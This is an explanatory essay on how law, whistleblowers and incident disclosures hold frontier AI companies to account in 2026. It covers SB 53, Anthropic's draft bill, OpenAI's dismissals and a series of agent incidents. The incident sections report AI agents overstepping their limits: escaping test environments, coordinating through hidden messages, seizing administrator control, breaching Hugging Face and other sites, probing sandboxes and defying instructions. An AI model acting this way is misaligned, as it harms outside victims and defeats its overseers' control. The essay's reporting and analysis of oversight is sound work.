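California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these promises legally enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, a requirement that would have covered the missing cards. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists other provisions of the bill, such as a duty to report safety incidents within 15 days and whistleblower protections.

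SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason, so the law wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston says the law basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

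In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in tests. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. Nathan Calvin,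 a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Outsiders could make this argument only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. The attorney general could bring a case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

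The penalties may also be too small to deter developers. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In a hypothetical case where releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a developer and involves five violations, the developer would come out $45 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the maximum fines. The law could then deter it only through bad publicity or the prospect of a wider investigation.

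California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The case followed a cyberattack in July by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

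The lawsuit is still largely about broken promises. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Even so, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted in response to the state's questions that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, an admission that critics had no way to compel.

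Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices, which could cost the company far more than fines under SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that he was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

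Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued five developers under the same unfair competition law, with Whitmer among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. A 2023 ruling lets some organisations count staff time spent responding to the conduct as such a loss, but the groups could still lose on this point, as the phone customers did before Snowden's leak.

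So far, SB 53 has made broken promises easier to document. The state took visible action only after an attack with an outside victim, and it could have done so without SB 53.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority over AI unless Congress passed a strong federal law. On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Some congressional staff already knew about the draft, but safety advocates, the public and probably much of Anthropic's workforce learned of it from the leak.

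Anthropic's draft bill would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that independent evaluators would inspect developers, and that developers could pay them directly if the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, including much of SB 53.

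Most safety advocates who commented on Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill were hostile to it. The blogger thezvi collected many of the first reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin said the bill would leave people less protected than they are under existing law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said it was weaker than Anthropic's own June proposal. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft pretty reasonable and praised its rules on evaluators' access to information, but objected that the government wouldn't license the evaluators.

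Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and other problems, noted that a stop order would expire after 45 days and the government would then have to prove its case again. The draft also included a clause that seemed meant to remove states' power to halt a dangerous model. A drafting error left that clause unconnected to the rest, so as written the states would have kept the power.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon published a long reply, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that lawmakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that the danger thresholds came from California law. He defended the role of the courts as protection against a government that might abuse the power to halt a model.

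Anthropic had some reason to worry about this. In June the Trump administration had ordered it to restrict foreign access to two of its models at once, and later lifted the order, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Wiblin accepts that the fear was reasonable, but says the natural response was to leave more power with the states.

By October 20, four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, and that Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping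 around for lenient evaluators.

The company kept the requirement for a judge's approval, though Cimino said the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody could use the power. It also kept its proposal that federal law override state law on testing disclosures and incident reports. Its offer to let states keep their power over shutdowns was less generous than it sounded, because it could still lobby them not to use that power. In a letter to California's governor dated October 15, the day before the leak, Anthropic had opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" for entire models.

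Wiblin says Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but blamed poor communication. Wiblin thinks the disagreement was about substance, since Anthropic still hadn't offered to let states halt a model.

On November 30 Amodei published a new proposal that went much further. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could add stricter rules. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, which seems to answer Bullock's objection. The government could block the training or use of a model under certain conditions. Amodei also argued that a single company backing out of voluntary pledges such as the White House accord could endanger the public, though his own company had dropped its pause pledge in February.

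The critics can claim only part of the credit for this. On November 19, eleven days before Amodei's proposal, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced that the bill would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The midterm elections had also given Democrats, who mostly opposed overriding state laws, a majority in the next House. Once the leading House bill had changed, Anthropic had less to gain by defending its old position. In October, Cimino had said the company was already working on some of the new ideas.

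The promise to revise the draft is better evidence that criticism works, because it came within four days and before either of those events. It was also an easy promise to make, since changing a draft bill doesn't delay a model or reduce revenue. Wiblin believes such criticism works partly because AI companies fear their employees will conclude that they are the bad guys, and he urged Anthropic's staff to object to the bill internally.

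## AI company staff who disclose

Staff at AI companies know far more than outside critics, but they depend on the company for pay and equity and have usually promised to keep its secrets. The clearest success so far came after one former employee risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned.

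Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and didn't sign its exit agreement, which banned criticism of the company. On May 11 he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he hadn't signed and that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. About a week after the article, OpenAI told former employees that it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and release them from the ban unless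 it bound both sides.

More than 500 people may have signed these agreements, according to a forum post that AIWI cites. They all knew the terms, but none could safely say so. Berstler describes similar open secrets, in which a rule forbids people to mention the rule itself, but here a contract enforced the silence. Most current employees probably didn't know what OpenAI would ask of them when they left.

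Those current employees were probably the most important audience, because the agreements threatened their own money and OpenAI had recently seen their collective power. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was back within five days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) explains that most of the staff had threatened to quit, and that their equity could be worth millions because of OpenAI's commercial prospects. Six months after signing the letter, staff learned that the company could threaten to take that equity away.

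The claim that OpenAI acted out of fear of its own staff is an inference. OpenAI also gave up little by reversing the terms, since it said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and the terms may not have been legally valid. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the equity provisions, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them.

OpenAI gave up the practice as well as apologizing for it. The change also spread to Anthropic, where a co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June 1 and wouldn't enforce the old ones. However, only five former OpenAI employees have publicly confirmed their release, and Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. No law stopped other companies from using the same terms.

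### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and said that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling the public about the risks. They asked AI companies to:

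- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism
- create an anonymous way to report concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and still leads a team there.

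The signatories disclosed very little. Platformer points out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Confidentiality may explain the lack of detail, but readers couldn't tell whether the signatories had a serious charge they couldn't describe or only a vague one.

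The letter probably explains little of what OpenAI did, because OpenAI had already promised to drop the ban on criticism and had opened an anonymous hotline in April. It never accepted the letter's fourth request in full. OpenAI (2026) still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and forbids the latter except where the law protects the disclosure.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting to regulators. The SEC can penalise companies for this, but neither it nor OpenAI has said publicly whether the SEC took any action. Five senators wrote to Altman that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley did so in August. Grassley later introduced a federal whistleblower bill.

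### What OpenAI's policy promises

AIWI's case study gives both April and October 2024 as the date when OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns. October is almost certainly right, because AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also gives that month, and April was when OpenAI opened the hotline. OpenAI said in October that it had long had such a policy internally.

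On January 12, 2026, OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with one of 13 pages. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations and judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. For example, OpenAI gave its compliance team a larger role, so that handling complaints depends less on lawyers whose job is to protect the company. It also made AI safety a separate category of concern and set deadlines for replying. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so they may not have caused these changes.

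AIWI also found that the policy doesn't make OpenAI's promise not to retaliate legally binding beyond what statutes require, and that it offers no appeal to an employee who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI's assessment was preliminary and covered only the policy's text, so it shows little about how OpenAI treats people who complain. Among OpenAI's competitors, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had no public whistleblowing policy at the time, while Anthropic had released one on breaches of its own safety framework.

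OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees report to outside authorities without telling the company first. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of other communication channels. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The policy says this is not a formal investigation. The check helps if the decision-makers don't know about a danger. But an employee who thinks the decision-makers know about the danger and are choosing badly may only be told that they have already considered it.

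### Whether companies fear losing their staff

Wiblin thinks criticism of AI companies has achieved a lot for the effort put into it. He says that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing disillusioned staff, who would be hard to replace.

AIWI's collection of whistleblower cases from AI and other technology companies gives him some support. In all six cases where the whistleblower was named, the company made some change afterwards. But AIWI chose the 22 cases it published, 16 of them anonymous, from more than 70, and disclosures that achieved something are easier to find. The changes also varied a lot in importance. Google abandoned a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned and campaigned against it. After Shane Jones reported that Microsoft's image generator made violent and sexual pictures, the company updated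 some safety features but kept the product on the market.

Google's agreement with the Pentagon is a harder test. In early 2026 the US Defense Department was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Newspapers reported on Google's negotiations, so its staff knew about them. They also had a precedent, because Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested.

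Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he didn't expect Google to care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned. He thought a few stars who were very hard to replace would matter much more, and perhaps only one, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

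About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. At Turner's request, Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Defense Department. The New York Times reported that Google employees' involvement in the brief made some officials worry that Google might back out of a deal. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight, and had lunch with Dean, who didn't take up the idea of running the oversight body. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work.

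Google signed anyway, as the press reported on April 27, and Turner resigned. According to him, the contract said only that the Pentagon "should not" use the models in certain ways, which isn't binding.

The Pentagon could harm an AI company more than the company's staff could. Fortune (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic has challenged in court. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's, so unhappy Google staff could move to few large employers that had refused such terms.

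Turner's distinction between ordinary engineers and stars also matters, because a company loses more when a star leaves. But even a star has little influence over a decision if executives think he is unlikely to leave because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a Pentagon deal would cost a company 500. If a hundred engineers would resign over the deal and each costs 1 to replace, signing costs the company 100, so it signs. If losing its chief scientist would cost 1,000, but executives see only a 10% chance that he will leave over the deal, the expected loss is again 100 and the company still signs. It refuses only if they put that chance above 50%.

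The contract contained no binding limits, so Turner suspects that Dean never threatened to leave. But Turner can't know what Dean told Pichai in private. Dean did leave Google in August, though no public information connects his departure to the deal. The case therefore doesn't show that a credible threat from a star employee would have failed, only that petitions from hundreds of staff weren't enough when the government was pushing the other way.

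The exit agreements were different because they put every employee's own money at risk, and OpenAI could drop the agreements and lose almost nothing. A company probably has most reason to fear its staff when its conduct harms them personally. Staff who object to what the company does to other people have to give up something of their own to pose the same threat.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It called them into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. The date comes from The Free Press Journal.

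All three had worked on how people can keep control of AI systems. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve this ability. In August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build designs that hide the reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July cyberattack by the company's agents. Wang and more than a thousand other staff at AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development.

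They had also spoken in public. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and nothing in writing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. In September, she said, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported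 it immediately.

On October 8, the fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They said that everything they had done was within the scope of their jobs, and that they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's new designs. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

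OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter but didn't describe it. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed that the industry must keep its models open to monitoring. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

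### The leak investigation

Later in October the Wall Street Journal reported that the dismissals resulted from a search for a leaker. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reprints the Journal's account. On September 1, The Information had claimed that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company announced an internal investigation.

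Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of leaking to the press and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and had helped METR with its investigation. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

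Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to in her conduct.

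Nobody has publicly shown that the researchers gave Greenblatt any secrets, or that he passed secrets to a reporter. The deleted messages can't prove or disprove either claim. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but they make it harder for him to prove his innocence.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety either. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person, though OpenAI dismissed all three at once. But one investigation can turn up different violations by different people. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to look for a leak about its model designs, and it had tolerated Korbak's public criticism until then.

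Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have wanted only to protect its designs, and suspected these researchers because they talked to outsiders about safety, which was part of their work. Dismissing them would then discourage such conversations, even if nobody meant it to. OpenAI's written findings, checked by someone it doesn't pay, would be better evidence, along with a comparison with how it treats staff outside safety who use Signal or open the wrong email.

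OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By February 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to work out who could have seen the information. Employees who want to follow Martin's advice and leak anonymously now have more reason to worry about being identified.

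### After the dismissals

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying this, and nobody has measured whether employees have become less willing to speak. If they are right, outside evaluators will find it harder to learn what to investigate.

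The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI hadn't done so by late October, when it said it had run a pilot with staff from METR and Redwood Research inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access like that of its own employees, but not to information about model designs, which was also the most sensitive subject in the OpenAI dispute.

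Koch, Turner and Amber Scorah note in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. They think companies that police themselves will share only what they want to. Koch runs AIWI, and all three authors have campaigned on such issues, but it is true that the accord gave the researchers no legal protection.

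On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight exists. Their letter couldn't compel OpenAI to comply, but from January, when Democrats take control of the House, their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony.

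The dismissals weaken Wiblin's argument, because OpenAI probably would not have dismissed three prominent safety staff in a single afternoon if its main worry were losing such people. But it then publicly praised them, endorsed their recommendations and promised that employees could still speak up, which suggests that it cared what the remaining staff thought.

### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, who can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, such as a manager with authority over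 them. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or an outside evaluator instead.

European Union rules protect disclosure to a wider audience. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. They can go public in some cases, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive offers much less protection to someone who objects to conduct that EU law allows. OpenAI also applies these rules only in its European offices, so they don't help its researchers in San Francisco.

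The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would ban retaliation, make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, and let whistleblowers sue in open court instead of private arbitration. As introduced, it would also protect staff who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress hadn't enacted the bill, and AIWI's case study describes it as still moving through Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

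Existing federal law is a poor substitute. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC. The act therefore doesn't protect an employee who reports fraud only to her manager.

The largest gap in protection is for disclosures about conduct that is dangerous but lawful. In April 2025, for example, insiders anonymously told journalists that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days. No American law required longer tests. SB 53 would now protect an employee with the same complaint if the company had promised longer tests in its published framework, or if she reasonably believed that the short ones created a catastrophic danger. It wouldn't protect her if the company had made no such promise and she feared only a smaller harm, such as bad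 medical advice from a model.

The three researchers' legal protection could also depend on whom they told. Balesni said that he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. SB 53 might protect those conversations if he reasonably believed that models with hidden reasoning posed a catastrophic danger, but it is much less likely to protect messages to Greenblatt. If one of the researchers sued and showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. That would be hard to do without telling the court what the breach of trust was.

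## Disclosures of AI safety incidents in 2026

Victims of a company's misconduct can also disclose it, and they usually depend on the company less than its staff do. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses a computer to carry out a long task by itself.) Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, although some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May.

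### How the Hugging Face attack came out

Most of the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, they began leaving messages for one another on an internal server in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the server crashed on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

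OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. If so, the warning signs weren't an open secret at OpenAI, because the one team that knew about them couldn't stop the tests and the people who could didn't know. The company has conceded that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

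The attack then became public in stages:

- July 16: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but didn't know whose model was responsible.
- July 17: OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.
- July 19: A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test.
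- July 20: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.
- July 21: OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, a day after it made the connection, but it had little to gain by waiting because Hugging Face already had the server's name and could have published it. The alert on July 19 didn't depend on Hugging Face's announcement, so OpenAI might have discovered the attack anyway. But without the announcement, the two companies could have settled the matter privately.

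Hugging Face chose not to attack OpenAI in public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. OpenAI had also given Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity models. The praise may have been sincere, but this access could also have given Hugging Face a reason not to criticize OpenAI.

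Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On July 28 it added that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, which does not rule out less severe cases.

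### Who disclosed the other incidents

Several of those cases became public in September. Koch, Turner and Scorah list incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare website and the websites of US government agencies. They write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to complaints about the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

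Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Google confirmed an incident of its own after press reports. The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

| Incident | Who knew first | Who disclosed it | Delay | Audience reached | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
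| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May; Hugging Face detected the attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Three days after the attack ended for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | Hugging Face's users and law enforcement, then the public | OpenAI shut down the main model and let outsiders investigate |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic | Three to four months after the earliest breach | The public | Anthropic later paused some tests and training |
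| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Outside investigators, then the press on September 4 | Weeks | The public | Altman admitted that OpenAI had been slow |
| Australian Medicare website (OpenAI) | Unclear | Public by September 23 | Unclear | The public | No step traceable to this case alone |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI, by September 25 | Weeks | US officials and the public | OpenAI announced a wider pause at about the same time |

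OpenAI was quickest to admit the attack on Hugging Face, a technically skilled victim that had its own evidence. That fits the conditional view, but five cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI may also have hurried because this attack was the most serious incident. The company sometimes disclosed incidents without a victim forcing it to. On July 20, the day before it admitted the attack, it described a separate incident in which a model ignored an instruction to share its results on Slack. The model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted publicly on the software site GitHub, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026).

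Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's statement may have led Anthropic to search its own records, much as OSHA's press releases seem to have improved safety at nearby workplaces. The timing alone can't prove this, and Anthropic may already have been planning to publish. In October, after the first rush of attention, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms or got around limits on their access to data. It said these had limited impact and involved no customer data, which the public mostly can't verify.

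### Which steps followed from disclosure

OpenAI took some measures that did not depend on publicity. It began stopping the test on July 19, before it had connected the alert with Hugging Face, and restricted the test machines' internet access the next day. Almost any company would do the same after finding an intruder in its own systems. On July 25, four days after its public statement, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack. By then both the agents' behavior and public criticism gave it reasons to act, and it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision.

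Publicity probably contributed more to the technical report and the outside investigation, because OpenAI could have repaired its systems without explaining anything to outsiders. OpenAI agreed on terms with METR and Redwood Research on July 29, eight days after its statement and amid public demands for details. Fortune (2026) described pressure on the company from security researchers and almost everyone else in the industry.

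The summer training pauses had at least two causes. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It attributes its new safeguards partly to the Hugging Face incident and partly to the capabilities of its next model, Astra, so some delay might have been necessary even without the attack.

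Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 after a new failure on September 20, when an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Associated Press instead reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI first stopped the affected training run and then extended the pause to other work when it disclosed the probing. In that case, disclosure may have broadened a pause that the new failure had started.

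On September 28 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Those results were the immediate reason, though OpenAI might have tolerated them more easily without the summer's news coverage of its agents.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, which makes them more convincing than an apology or a new policy document. But they don't show that escapes became rarer. The September escape came 25 days after OpenAI published a plan to restrict its agents' internet access. A count of escapes per thousand test runs before and after August would be much better evidence, especially if an outsider did the counting. The number of incidents OpenAI reports is a poor substitute, because the company has searched the records of millions of past runs since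 July and so will find more cases.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms:

- OpenAI invited them to its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.
- They could answer seven questions about which models took part in the attack and how the agents behaved, including one that OpenAI had added.
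- OpenAI chose the period they would study, June 26 to July 13.
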